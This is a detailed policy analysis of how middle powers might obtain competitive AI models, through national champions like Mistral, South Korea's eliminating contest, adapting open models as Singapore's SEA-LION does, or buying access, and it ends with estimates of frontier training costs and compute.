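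1. A large customer commits money for about five years, with no right to leave early.
2. Mistral adds up these commitments. They help it decide how much to build and where, and give lenders and investors evidence that it will have paying users.
3. Mistral raises the money and builds the data centres. The first has a capacity of 44 megawatts, measured by the electricity it can use, and an $830 million loan.
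4. When a site opens, the units turn into several years' access to it. Customers can spend them on any product in Mistral's computing service and change the mix as their needs change.

The first five customers are ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping company CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Mistral says their commitments can support infrastructure on a scale none of them could secure alone. Supporters of pooling say the same about governments. But these customers will get computing time and will neither vote on what Mistral trains nor own it.

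The units pay for training only indirectly. Data centres can serve customers during the day and train models at other times, or switch between the two as demand shifts. A company with signed orders can also borrow more easily to build them. But Mistral can't train on chips while a customer is using them, so if the units sell very well, it will need more capacity for its own models.

It is hard to judge how much demand the five orders represent, because Mistral has not published the prices, capacity or delivery dates. The Next Web points out that an order from an investor like ASML is weaker evidence of market demand than an order from an unrelated company. Another of the five buyers is an arm of the French state. Mistral also still has to do most of the building. It wants about 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, by 2030. Mensch has put the cost of a gigawatt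 at roughly $50 billion. At that rate, the 2027 target would cost about $10 billion, nearly three times what Mistral raised in September.

### South Korea's contest and Britain's consortium

South Korea wants several companies to compete before it picks winners. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, calls the country's wider AI programme "a massive state-led effort". In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build large models from scratch, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, which belongs to a games company. The ministry supports the teams with publicly funded chips and data, tests their models about every six months and removes the weakest teams. It planned to finish with two teams. It also expects the teams to publish models that other companies can build on.

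The first round, in January 2026, eliminated NC AI, which had the lowest score, and Naver Cloud. Naver Cloud had scored well enough to continue, but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent enough because part of it used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. In February the ministry gave a vacant place to the start-up Motif Technologies, which brought the number of teams to four.

Naver's removal from the contest shows how strictly the ministry defines a national model. Open weights let Naver use a Qwen component instead of paying to train its own. The contest forbids this because the government wants Korean companies to know how to build every part themselves. Whether the extra expense is wasteful depends on how much a country values that knowledge, which it can't get by using a cheaper foreign model.

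Britain has a looser arrangement. Cosine, a start-up about three years old, is organising a group of large companies to help design a model called Lumen Sovereign. Eleven of them, including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems, have signed memoranda of understanding, according to *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026). Cosine plans to train the model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer. When Cosine announced the project in June 2026, the British government was promising £400 million for computing under national control. Such memoranda usually record an intention to work together, so the eleven companies have promised much less than Mistral's five customers, who can't leave for five years.

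### Does this repeat the work that pooling would avoid?

Backing national companies still duplicates much of the training cost. If five governments each back a company, they end up with five similar base models, as in the earlier example of five developers. Share sales and advance orders change who pays and when, but someone still has to pay for all five models.

Companies can reduce the burden by selling abroad, which a national laboratory may not be able to do. About 40% of Mistral's revenue comes from outside Europe, according to Nolan. But Mistral, Cohere and several others are all pursuing organisations that want neither an American nor a Chinese supplier, and they can't all make up for a small home market by selling to the same customers.

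Supporters of competition have a better reply, which is that nobody knows in advance which training methods will work. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of finding a much cheaper method. One team working alone will probably fail. If five teams try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%

If the method halved the cost of every later model, it might be worth four failed attempts. Rivals also let governments compare laboratories. With only one, it is hard to tell whether progress is slow because the work is difficult or because the laboratory is badly managed.

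The calculation assumes that the teams try different things. If all five follow the same published recipe with slightly different data, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the real figure is closer to 30%. If one team succeeds but keeps its method secret, the other four governments have paid for work that helps a competitor.

A joint laboratory could also run five experiments before choosing what to train at full size, much as Abecassis and colleagues propose. This would keep much of the variety without paying for five final runs. But a single institution may not let its teams disagree. A director who has committed the budget to one approach has reasons to stop funding the others, while an independent company could pursue them without that director's permission.

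South Korea's contest is a compromise between the two. The government funds several teams at the start, when it knows least about them, and fewer as it learns more. A group of countries could do the same, but some would have to keep paying for another country's team after their own had lost. The Korean ministry could drop Naver, one of the country's best-known technology companies, because all the teams answered to one government.

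The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* reports that the heads of Mistral, Airbus, ASML and four other large firms want the EU to make mergers easier and build up home-grown champions. A larger company could pay for a larger training run. But if each country protects one champion with public money and guaranteed orders, there may be little domestic competition left to produce better methods.

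Foreign competition will remain in any case, much of it from open models. Huxiu describes a customer that dropped Mistral shortly before Mensch's essay became widely known. It switched to the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, ran them on European servers and halved its costs. One customer proves little, but the case is an example of market discipline, because Mistral had to compete with a better offer. It is also a warning to governments that a national company can spend public money on a model and still lose customers at home to a foreign model that is free to download.

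### How open the companies are

Rival companies save one another the most effort when they publish how they work. In practice, they mostly publish the results.

Openness is central to Mistral's business, but the company did not release the training data or code for Large 3, so a competitor would have to work out for itself how to make a similar model.

Since August, Mistral has also offered other developers' open models on its servers, beginning with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. This makes Mistral less dependent on its own models, since it can earn money from whichever open model its customers prefer. It also makes government support for Mistral less likely to produce the national model that governments hope for.

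Cohere's Command A+ is open-weight too. The five original Korean teams all published their first-round weights online, with LG using its own licence. Cosine advertises Lumen as "sovereign" and for the UK only, which describes who will control the model but does not commit the company to releasing it.

Of these arrangements, only South Korea's makes public support depend on release. Canada's conditions allow Cohere to keep its next model closed, and Mistral's advance customers are buying computing time regardless of what it publishes. A government that wants an open model from a national company would have to write that requirement into the contract, preferably before paying.

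## The case for adapting or buying models made elsewhere

A third group recommends that countries leave frontier pretraining to others and adapt or buy the resulting models. The customer that left Mistral for Chinese models on European servers did this on a small scale.

### Leaving the race

The best-known advocate is Ursula von der Leyen, whose position Mistral's chief executive attacked in "Build or surrender". On 16 September 2026 she told the European Parliament that Europe does not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, call this a major shift from 2025, when the official line was that European AI was "essential to Europe's future independence". She now expects Europe to excel at using AI in factories, hospitals, farming and autonomous driving. However, Nieuws.nl's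 *Von der Leyen* (2026) reports that she also wants Europe to keep trying to stay in the race with the United States and China.

Max Junestrand, who runs Legora, a maker of AI tools for lawyers, calls a European frontier laboratory wishful thinking. He sees models as an input like any other and thinks the value lies in what companies build with them. In October he called software sovereignty "kind of an excuse for companies who are not bold enough to compete globally", according to Constantin (2026), *Legora’s Max Junestrand says sovereignty belongs in energy, not apps*. Legora runs entirely on models from American laboratories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking*, points out that money Europe does not spend on a laboratory is available to companies like his. A European laboratory would also benefit Legora, however, by giving it another supplier.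 European customers have waited longer than American ones for the newest models, which Junestrand agrees is a competitive disadvantage.

*Why Europe must step out of this AI race* makes the fullest argument for leaving. Caudron says that Europe can't win a contest that others defined, and that trying to stay a permanent third would make it more dependent, because it would be building its models with American technology. He compares frontier models to a Ferrari, which is of no use to someone reorganising public transport in Paris. He argues that last year's models can still do most of what companies and governments need, so open-weight models will usually be enough.

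Anton Leicht, who estimated the cost of the $500 billion project described earlier, gives similar advice but starts from the opposite premise, that middle powers may need the very best AI. *Import Imperatives* (Leicht, February 2026) argues that companies with weaker models could lose to competitors with stronger ones, and that a country's cyberdefences could fail against better-equipped attackers. Leicht thinks middle powers are extremely unlikely to build frontier models themselves, so they should import them. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) says the race middle powers can lead is the one to bring frontier AI into their governments and economies.

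These premises lead to different policies. If Caudron is right, a country can download a good open model and not worry much about losing access to the best closed ones, but if Leicht is right, the country also needs a dependable contract.

Mensch replied in October that Europe would get "leftovers", and that applications built on American or Chinese models would cause a "big trade balance problem". In Constantin's report on the dispute, Jarek Kutylowski, the chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, said that software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the United States. This is a stronger objection to buying models than to adapting them, since a company that runs a free open model on European servers doesn't pay a foreign developer for each answer, though it still has to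 buy the chips from abroad.

Soares and Jahangir report that Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, agrees that Europe need not win the race to build ever larger models. But she says it needs enough technical expertise in models and hardware to keep any lead in applications. People who have never trained a model may be worse at judging and improving one. Adapting models keeps some of that skill at home, because it involves much of the same work on a smaller scale.

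### How Singapore adapts other people's models

AI Singapore's SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, is the best-documented case. AI Singapore trained the first versions from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. It has built later versions on models that other developers released.

Developers train most versions in two stages. The first, continued pretraining, resumes the original training on new text, so the model learns more Thai or Tamil while keeping most of what it already knew. The second is post-training, partly in those languages. Developers measure the text in tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are often short words or parts of longer ones.

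A model trained further on only new text tends to lose old skills. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran small trials of different training mixtures for the third version and chose 55% Southeast Asian text, 25% English and 20% computer code. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 further on that mixture. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the newest version, which starts from Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Both papers measure progress with SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages.

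| Starting model | Text added, in tokens | Continued pretraining | SEA-HELM before | SEA-HELM after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 200 billion | 64 chips, 6 days | 41.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 200 billion | 64 chips, 10 days | 55.3 | 69.4 |
| Nemotron 3, 30 billion | 150 billion | 32 chips, 5 days | 46.1 | 51.6 |
| Nemotron 3, 120 billion | 33.5 billion | 32 chips, 8 days | 49.3 | 63.4 |

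The scores can be compared only within a row or between the two models of one version, because AI Singapore has since changed the tests and added languages. AI Singapore also helped develop SEA-HELM, so an outside test would be stronger evidence, but gains of up to 20 points are still large.

Continued pretraining of the biggest model used about 6,000 chip-hours, which would cost $24,000 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. Mistral's run for Large 4 used nearly a thousand times as many chip-hours, though Large 4 is a much bigger model. AI Singapore also had to pay for staff, data, trial runs and post-training, but a small country could still afford many projects of this kind.

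The larger Nemotron model improved by more than twice as many points as the smaller one after seeing less than a quarter as much new text, so more text does not explain the gains. In the third version, continued pretraining alone added only 6 or 7 points, and post-training accounted for much of the rest. Ng and colleagues used about 7.3 million pairs of instructions and answers in the main multilingual stage, 5 million of them generated by Gemma and Qwen models. AI Singapore therefore got both its starting weights and most of this instruction data from foreign models.

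### Why SEA-LION keeps changing its base

AI Singapore has switched or added starting models several times. Ng and colleagues chose Gemma 2 because it did best on multilingual tests, and included Llama to show that their method would also work on a weaker model. William Tjhi, AI Singapore's head of artificial intelligence, gives another reason for choosing Gemma in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*: its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, suits the region's languages better than other models' tokenizers do.

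In November 2025 AI Singapore released a model adapted from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. According to TechNode (2025), Alibaba had trained the original on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, and the adaptation added 100 billion more from Southeast Asia. The addition was less than 0.3% of the original amount. Computer Weekly reports that the adapted model handles Thai and Burmese script better and runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which matters to small businesses that can't afford a data centre.

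Ho (2026), in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*, describes the change as a swap from Llama to Qwen and as part of a contest between American and Chinese companies for Singapore. Alibaba supplied technical support as well as the weights, and it gains a prominent user. AI Singapore did not move entirely to Qwen, however, and also built a fourth version on Google's Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* ranks that version fourth of 55 models on SEA-HELM and first for Tamil and Filipino. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* names a further base model, Apertus, from Switzerland, another middle power.

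Switching base models takes little computing but can change who benefits. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on another Southeast Asian model, reports that AI Singapore trained the Gemma 3 version on about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages. The text for the Qwen version covered seven languages and left out Khmer and Lao. For the later *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore skipped continued pretraining and relied on post-training a newer Qwen model. By September 2026 it had also used Nemotron as a base, so SEA-LION models have started from the work of five outside developers.

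### What adaptation cannot add

The strongest technical objection to adapting a model is that adaptation can't supply abilities the base model lacks. SEA-LION suggests that adaptation can supply some missing language ability, but that the objection is closer to the truth for general ability.

On SEA-HELM's main language tasks, Llama's Tamil score rose from 15 to 44, so a model can learn much of a language it barely knew. The starting model still mattered, since the adapted Llama beat unmodified Gemma but remained more than 7 points behind Gemma adapted the same way. Scores on a set of English tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning rose by only 2.5 points for Llama and 6.6 for Gemma, and some of that gain probably came from the millions of English maths and coding examples in post-training. Both models are small, and a well-funded team might do better with a larger one, but these results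 don't suggest that cheap adaptation can turn an average model into a frontier one.

Continued pretraining can also damage a model's existing abilities. Ng and colleagues found that it had eroded the models' ability to follow instructions. They recovered this ability with more training and by merging (combining the weights of several related models), but this took extra stages, and one merge slightly lowered the average SEA-HELM score.

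The tokenizer is harder to change. *SEA-LION-v4.8* keeps Nvidia's original, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. The model can therefore read only about a fifth as much text in these languages at once, and an answer takes roughly five times the computing. However good the training data is, a Tamil speaker gets a slower, more expensive service than an English speaker. AI Singapore could expand the tokenizer's vocabulary, but it would then have to change the parts of the network that read and write tokens. The larger model still made especially big gains in Tamil and Burmese, so a poor tokenizer does not prevent progress.

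Filipino has a simpler problem, which is that AI Singapore put no dedicated Filipino text into the latest continued pretraining. Any improvement had to come from other languages or general gains. More Filipino data could fix that. A country with its own pretraining run could fix both problems from the start. This is a good argument for national or shared base models in languages that the big developers neglect.

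### If the developer stops releasing

Mensch raised the other main objection, that developers who adapt models depend on others to keep releasing them openly. Leicht agrees, even though he opposes building national frontier models, and warns that Chinese developers could change policy once middle powers rely on them.

Nobody can recall a released model from those who have downloaded it, so AI Singapore can keep using and retraining every base model it holds, within the terms of the licence. This protects services that already work but doesn't provide newer models. If every developer stopped releasing open models today and closed models kept improving at the same pace, open models would go from about four months behind to about 16 months behind after a year.

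AI Singapore's record is a better reply, because the programme has reduced its reliance on any single developer. When Meta moved away from open models, AI Singapore could use Google's, Alibaba's or Nvidia's. A project that keeps its own training data and tests can move to a new base model for a small part of the cost of training one. It would still be exposed if all the good suppliers stopped releasing open models at once, although Lambert expects small models to stay open.

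There is also a limit to how many developers can follow this advice. A developer that adapts another's model is a free-rider, like the sixth developer in the earlier example. If every middle power adapted models and none trained them, all the base models would come from the United States and China. Singapore can use Apertus only because Swiss institutions paid to train it.

### Buying access to closed models

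For countries that want the strongest models, the alternative is a contract. Leicht does not think ordinary subscriptions are enough, because young companies often change their prices and products. He wants governments to sign framework agreements with the major developers. These would provide models for the government and set terms on which the country's businesses could buy them. He distinguishes three dangers, each with its own remedy:

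- A supplier raises its prices or offers a worse version. The buyer needs software that works with several models, and data centre contracts that don't tie it to one developer.
- A supplier cuts the amount it provides, perhaps because it wants the chips for its own training. Nobody can stockpile answers from a model, so the buyer needs several sources of inference in different countries and some computing at home.
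- A government cuts off access completely. The buyer needs secure data centres for the most sensitive uses, and an allied developer with a weaker model as a fallback.

The last remedy gives Mistral a role even in a plan to import models, since Leicht suggests that European allies might jointly keep it going as a reserve. He would limit support for such companies because governments that have paid for a national model may force their own offices and businesses to use it. They may also put off harder decisions for years while they wait for the model to catch up. Leicht doesn't say who would pay for the staff and new models that even a little-used reserve needs.

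Anthropic's models were suspended in June, four months after he wrote this. Contracts with a developer would not have prevented the suspension, because the US government ordered it. He still preferred access deals afterwards, because he thought allies could make the American industry depend on them too.

Chatham House proposes that a country find one or two specialities in the AI supply chain, invest in them, block foreign takeovers, and exchange what it makes for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing. It thinks many middle powers would do best to align deliberately with either the United States or China. Judith Dada proposes that they bargain together instead. According to guywj's summary in *The Future's Not Set*, her Economist article lists what a coalition could offer or withhold, including Dutch chip-making machines, South Korean memory chips and Canadian and Norwegian energy.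 Each gives little bargaining power alone, and a coalition would be harder to pressure. But a coalition would need much of the political agreement that is hard to reach for a joint laboratory, and a member could still accept a better private offer from Washington.

The economist Cristina Caffarra calls the whole approach a trap in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026). She objects less to the claim that frontier models are useful than to the idea that Europe should make almost any concession to get them, such as cheap energy and easy permits for American cloud companies. Her earlier attack on "Alliance Engine" is about factories. Leicht now accepts that Europe has valuable industrial data and expertise and lacks only the frontier models to use with them. Caffarra replies that connecting them to those models would let American laboratories capture the part of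 the economy where Europe is still strong. The risk is greatest if a factory's data and working methods end up inside one supplier's system. A contract that let the factory take them elsewhere would reduce the risk, but the supplier has little reason to offer one.

How safe it is to buy models depends partly on how the market develops. Gahntz (2026) regards this as unsettled and describes four scenarios in *Who Wins AI?*. In one, training becomes cheap and models become interchangeable, like medicines after their patents expire, so buyers could easily change supplier. In another, models are interchangeable but so expensive to make that only a few giant companies sell them, as with crude oil. Switching would still be easy, but the sellers could restrict supply. In a third, which would be the worst for buyers, each new generation costs more and no rival has an equivalent. In the fourth, many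 specialised models lead in different fields, and a middle power could make some of them itself.

### Buying from one another

Brookings proposes using public purchasing to create suppliers as well as to find them. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of services, works and supplies a year. One per cent of that would be €20 billion a year, compared with the up to €10 billion that the EU and its governments are offering for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. Most of the €2 trillion has little to do with AI, so the comparison shows how much governments spend rather than how much they could redirect.

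Under the proposal, partners such as the EU, Japan and South Korea would each promise a defined share of their purchases in certain categories over a fixed period, starting with areas such as critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and robotics. The promises would be binding, so a company could borrow against the expected revenue and invest before it had a large market, as Airbus did with its first orders. Japanese and Korean companies could compete for European contracts, and vice versa. Early customers would provide operating data that suppliers could use to improve their products.

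Governments would redirect money they already spend, which avoids a fight over new EU taxes or joint borrowing. But World Trade Organization and EU rules restrict discrimination against some foreign suppliers. Brookings proposes that governments make full use of the security exceptions and justify the purchases by performance and reciprocity, not nationality alone. A European bill proposed in June 2026 would let public bodies consider factors other than price when they buy cloud and AI services. Brookings calls it a small step that may not change many decisions.

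Brookings still supports developing models at home through shared training runs and some joint research on base models. Companies and governments would then build their own products on top. Its suggested first project is Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and other machines. Noetra expects its first major model around the 2028 fiscal year and will need about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will still depend on an American supplier.

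On general models, Brookings is closer to Caudron. Cheap Chinese open weights make it harder to justify paying for another general model, and Brookings would have the group adapt foreign models wherever that is safe and inexpensive. It would have the group build its own mainly where the operator's identity and legal jurisdiction matter, as in hospitals, power grids and railways. A regulator might reject a Chinese control system in these sectors, whatever its price.

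Brookings and Leicht disagree most about guaranteed customers. Leicht fears that they will keep weak national companies in business and leave everyone else with worse tools. Brookings thinks good companies won't appear without them. Opening the tenders to several countries would preserve some competition, and restricting them to critical sectors would limit the harm if the products were poor. But a hospital that has to spend a fixed share of its budget within the group may still end up with a system it would not have chosen.

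## How much a competitive model costs and whether a pool could pay

Cost partly determines whether middle powers should build a model, back a company or buy from abroad. Published figures for an advanced model range from about $5 million to tens of billions of dollars, mostly because they measure different things. Some cover only the final training run, while others cover a year of research computing or the whole cluster of chips.

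### The run, the research and the cluster

The clearest figures on costs at the frontier are for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In 2025, about half of its compute went to research and training and half to inference. If that split still holds, OpenAI is spending about $25 billion on compute for research and training in 2026.

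Only a small part of this pays for the runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, less than a tenth of it on final runs. The rest went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and other work. The same share of this year's $25 billion would be about $2.5 billion, spread over every model OpenAI releases. Both shares come from earlier years, so the true figure could easily be half or double that.

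Denain and Wu then repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated how many arithmetic operations went into each released model and converted the total into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (operations per chip-hour at full speed × share of full speed achieved) × price per chip-hour

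| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The shares are rough estimates. About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Three companies are a small sample, but their budgets differ by a factor of 35, and all three spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs.

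The cluster is the largest cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, somewhat less than Mensch's $50 billion. If the site lasts five years, it costs about $8.5 billion a year, so a training run that filled it for three months would cost about $2.1 billion. Two correct estimates can therefore differ nearly twentyfold if one covers the training run and the other covers the cluster.

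### Mistral Large 4, worked through

Mistral has not published what Large 4 cost, but it has published enough for an estimate. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Franzen's report rounded to 4,000. Assume that the run took 90 days and that each chip would rent for $3 to $4 an hour:

3,800 chips × 24 hours × 90 days ≈ 8.2 million chip-hours

8.2 million chip-hours × $3 to $4 ≈ $25 million to $33 million

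The 90 days allow for the two months that Franzen reports and the three weeks of reinforcement learning that followed, with a little to spare. Two months alone would cost $16 million to $22 million. Mistral trained its previous model, Large 3, which had 675 billion weights, on 3,000 older H200 chips (Mistral, 2025). It did not say how long the training took, so the cost of Large 3 can't be calculated the same way.

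The estimate leaves out most of what Mistral had to pay for:

- Experiments and failed runs. If final runs take the same share of Mistral's R&D compute as they did at the three companies above, the computing behind Large 4 cost between $110 million and $340 million in all.
- Staff. Franzen reports a science team of roughly 300. At an assumed $200,000 each, they cost $60 million a year, about twice as much as the run. For older frontier models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI found that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost.
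- The up-front price of the chips. The rental price covers only the hours used. IntuitionLabs reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million to install 13,800 newer Nvidia chips near Paris, or about $60,000 per chip. At that price, 3,800 chips would cost about $230 million, and more if the loan did not cover the whole bill.
- Data, and inference for customers once the model is on sale.

When the weights came out, Mensch said, "In three years, Mistral raised roughly $6 billion" (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*). The final training run cost about $33 million, or about half of one per cent of that. A government that used the cost of Mistral's run as its budget for a national model would run out of money long before its own final run began.

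Mensch's own point was that other laboratories had raised hundreds of billions to develop "equivalent capabilities". That overstates Large 4's capabilities. In a blind comparison that Mistral published, graders preferred the coding answers of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4's 78% of the time. Large 4 does much better against other open-weight models. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes, it scored 19.7%, just ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 19.3%, and the other open models in Mistral's comparison. An experienced team with a large budget can still produce one of the best open-weight coding models with a run costing around $30 million.

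### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million bought

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek estimated that training cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many people compared this figure with the entire budgets of American laboratories and concluded that DeepSeek had made frontier AI almost free. This is the best-known example of confusing the cost of a training run with the cost of a whole development programme.

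The technical report said that the figure covered only the official training, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. If the final run took between a tenth and a quarter of DeepSeek's R&D compute, all the computing for V3 cost roughly $22 million to $56 million.

Still, DeepSeek's savings were real. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It guesses that o1, the OpenAI model that R1 nearly matched on some tests, took ten times as many. Epoch calls that guess speculative and adds that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

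### How fast the price rises

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. The compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Dividing five by 1.5 gives roughly the growth in cost.

Epoch's older analysis, which starts in 2016, found slower growth of 2.4 times a year. Abecassis and colleagues used that rate in the Blueprint, starting from Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, whose final training run cost about $480 million in 2025. The choice of rate matters little at first but a great deal by 2028.

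| Projected cost of the leading final run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 2.4 times a year, as in the Blueprint | $0.5 billion | $1.15 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| At 3.5 times a year | $0.5 billion | $1.7 billion | $5.9 billion | $21 billion |

Estimates for individual models have risen more slowly than either row. Poleg tracks the most expensive model to date in Epoch's database and finds that its cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling each year. But the database covers only some models, and leading laboratories publish little about their newest ones, so it probably misses the most expensive runs. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2024 that runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. A rough but reasonable guess for the largest single run in late 2026 is $1 billion to $2 billion.

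Total spending is easier to see. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also intends to set up its own data centres.

### What the Oxford Blueprint counts

Abecassis and colleagues put the existing computing capacity of the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work). The figure comes from Epoch's database of known clusters in October 2025. By the same count, China had 231,000 and the United States had 1,079,000.

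The database's count is low for everyone. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents that December, more than the database had found in the United States. It put Google DeepMind at about 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory at 1 million and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, at 0.6 million. The G7 figure is also out of date. If a new Nvidia chip does the work of about two and a half H100s, the 13,800 chips in Mistral's building near Paris equal nearly 35,000 H100s, more than two-fifths of the Blueprint's total.

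If a pool could nevertheless use all 79,000 at 30% of full speed for 90 days, it would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a little under twice the threshold in California's frontier AI law and about eight times what Large 4's chips could do in the same period. It would be enough to train a serious model, even if the run fell short of the largest American ones.

But a pool could not use all of them. Abecassis and colleagues don't estimate how much of the capacity is already booked, and the owners of much of it have their own plans for it. Scientists use the public supercomputers for climate models and physics as well as AI, so Leicht's proposal to take those machines over would meet resistance. Mistral needs its chips for its own models and for customers on five-year contracts. If the partners could get a quarter of the total, they would have about 20,000 H100-equivalents, roughly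 twice the cluster behind Large 4. They would lose some of that capacity because scattered clusters are hard to run together.

The planned machines matter more. The Blueprint lists Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 chips, France's Alice Recoque, and five EU gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If the EU builds all five gigafactories on time and gives every chip to one project, that project will have half a million new chips in 2027. They would equal about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, close to what Anthropic was using in December 2025. But the EU and its governments were still offering money for the gigafactories in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so 2027 looks optimistic for sites where construction has not started.

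Abecassis and colleagues value these European commitments at more than €20 billion, or about $23 billion. Anthropic would spend that in seven months at its third-quarter rate. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion this year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put their first-quarter investment at $156.1 billion. At that rate, the European commitments equal about two weeks of their spending. Much of that spending pays for inference and ordinary cloud services, so a pool that only trains models would not have to match it. Even so, the Blueprint's claim that members could train one frontier model is much more plausible than the idea that existing machines would let them keep training more.

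### Catching up with less computing

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier with far smaller budgets. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines three ways a developer can make up for such a gap, and asks whether each helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. A discovery that halves costs for every developer would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

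A developer can invent better algorithms, as DeepSeek did repeatedly, partly because it had to. A laboratory with small training runs also risks less by trying an untested design. But researchers need compute to find out which ideas still work in a large model, and some of the best ideas, including the transformer design used in today's language models, save a larger share of compute in larger runs. Richer laboratories also pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore expects richer laboratories to find new methods at least as fast as poorer ones.

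Copying a method costs less than inventing it. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of o1, OpenAI's first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, seven months after its release. The copier still has to work out the missing details and then train a model, which may take three months, while the leader continues to improve. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights and methods. Copying does not seem to remove the need for experiments, since MiniMax and Z.ai both still used most of their R&D compute on things other than final training runs.

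The third way, distillation, gives the follower the biggest advantage. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and often the reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar output. This training can take only a few billion tokens, compared with trillions for pretraining. DeepSeek tested how much of the stronger model's ability carries over by training several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on answers from R1 and evaluating them on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and hard science questions (GPQA).

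| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student model keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, but it loses more than half on GPQA. A developer that looked only at MATH would badly overestimate how much of the teacher's ability it had copied, and Epoch warns that distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. Students also miss some of what a model learns by trial and error, so the developer still has to build practice environments and do its own reinforcement learning.

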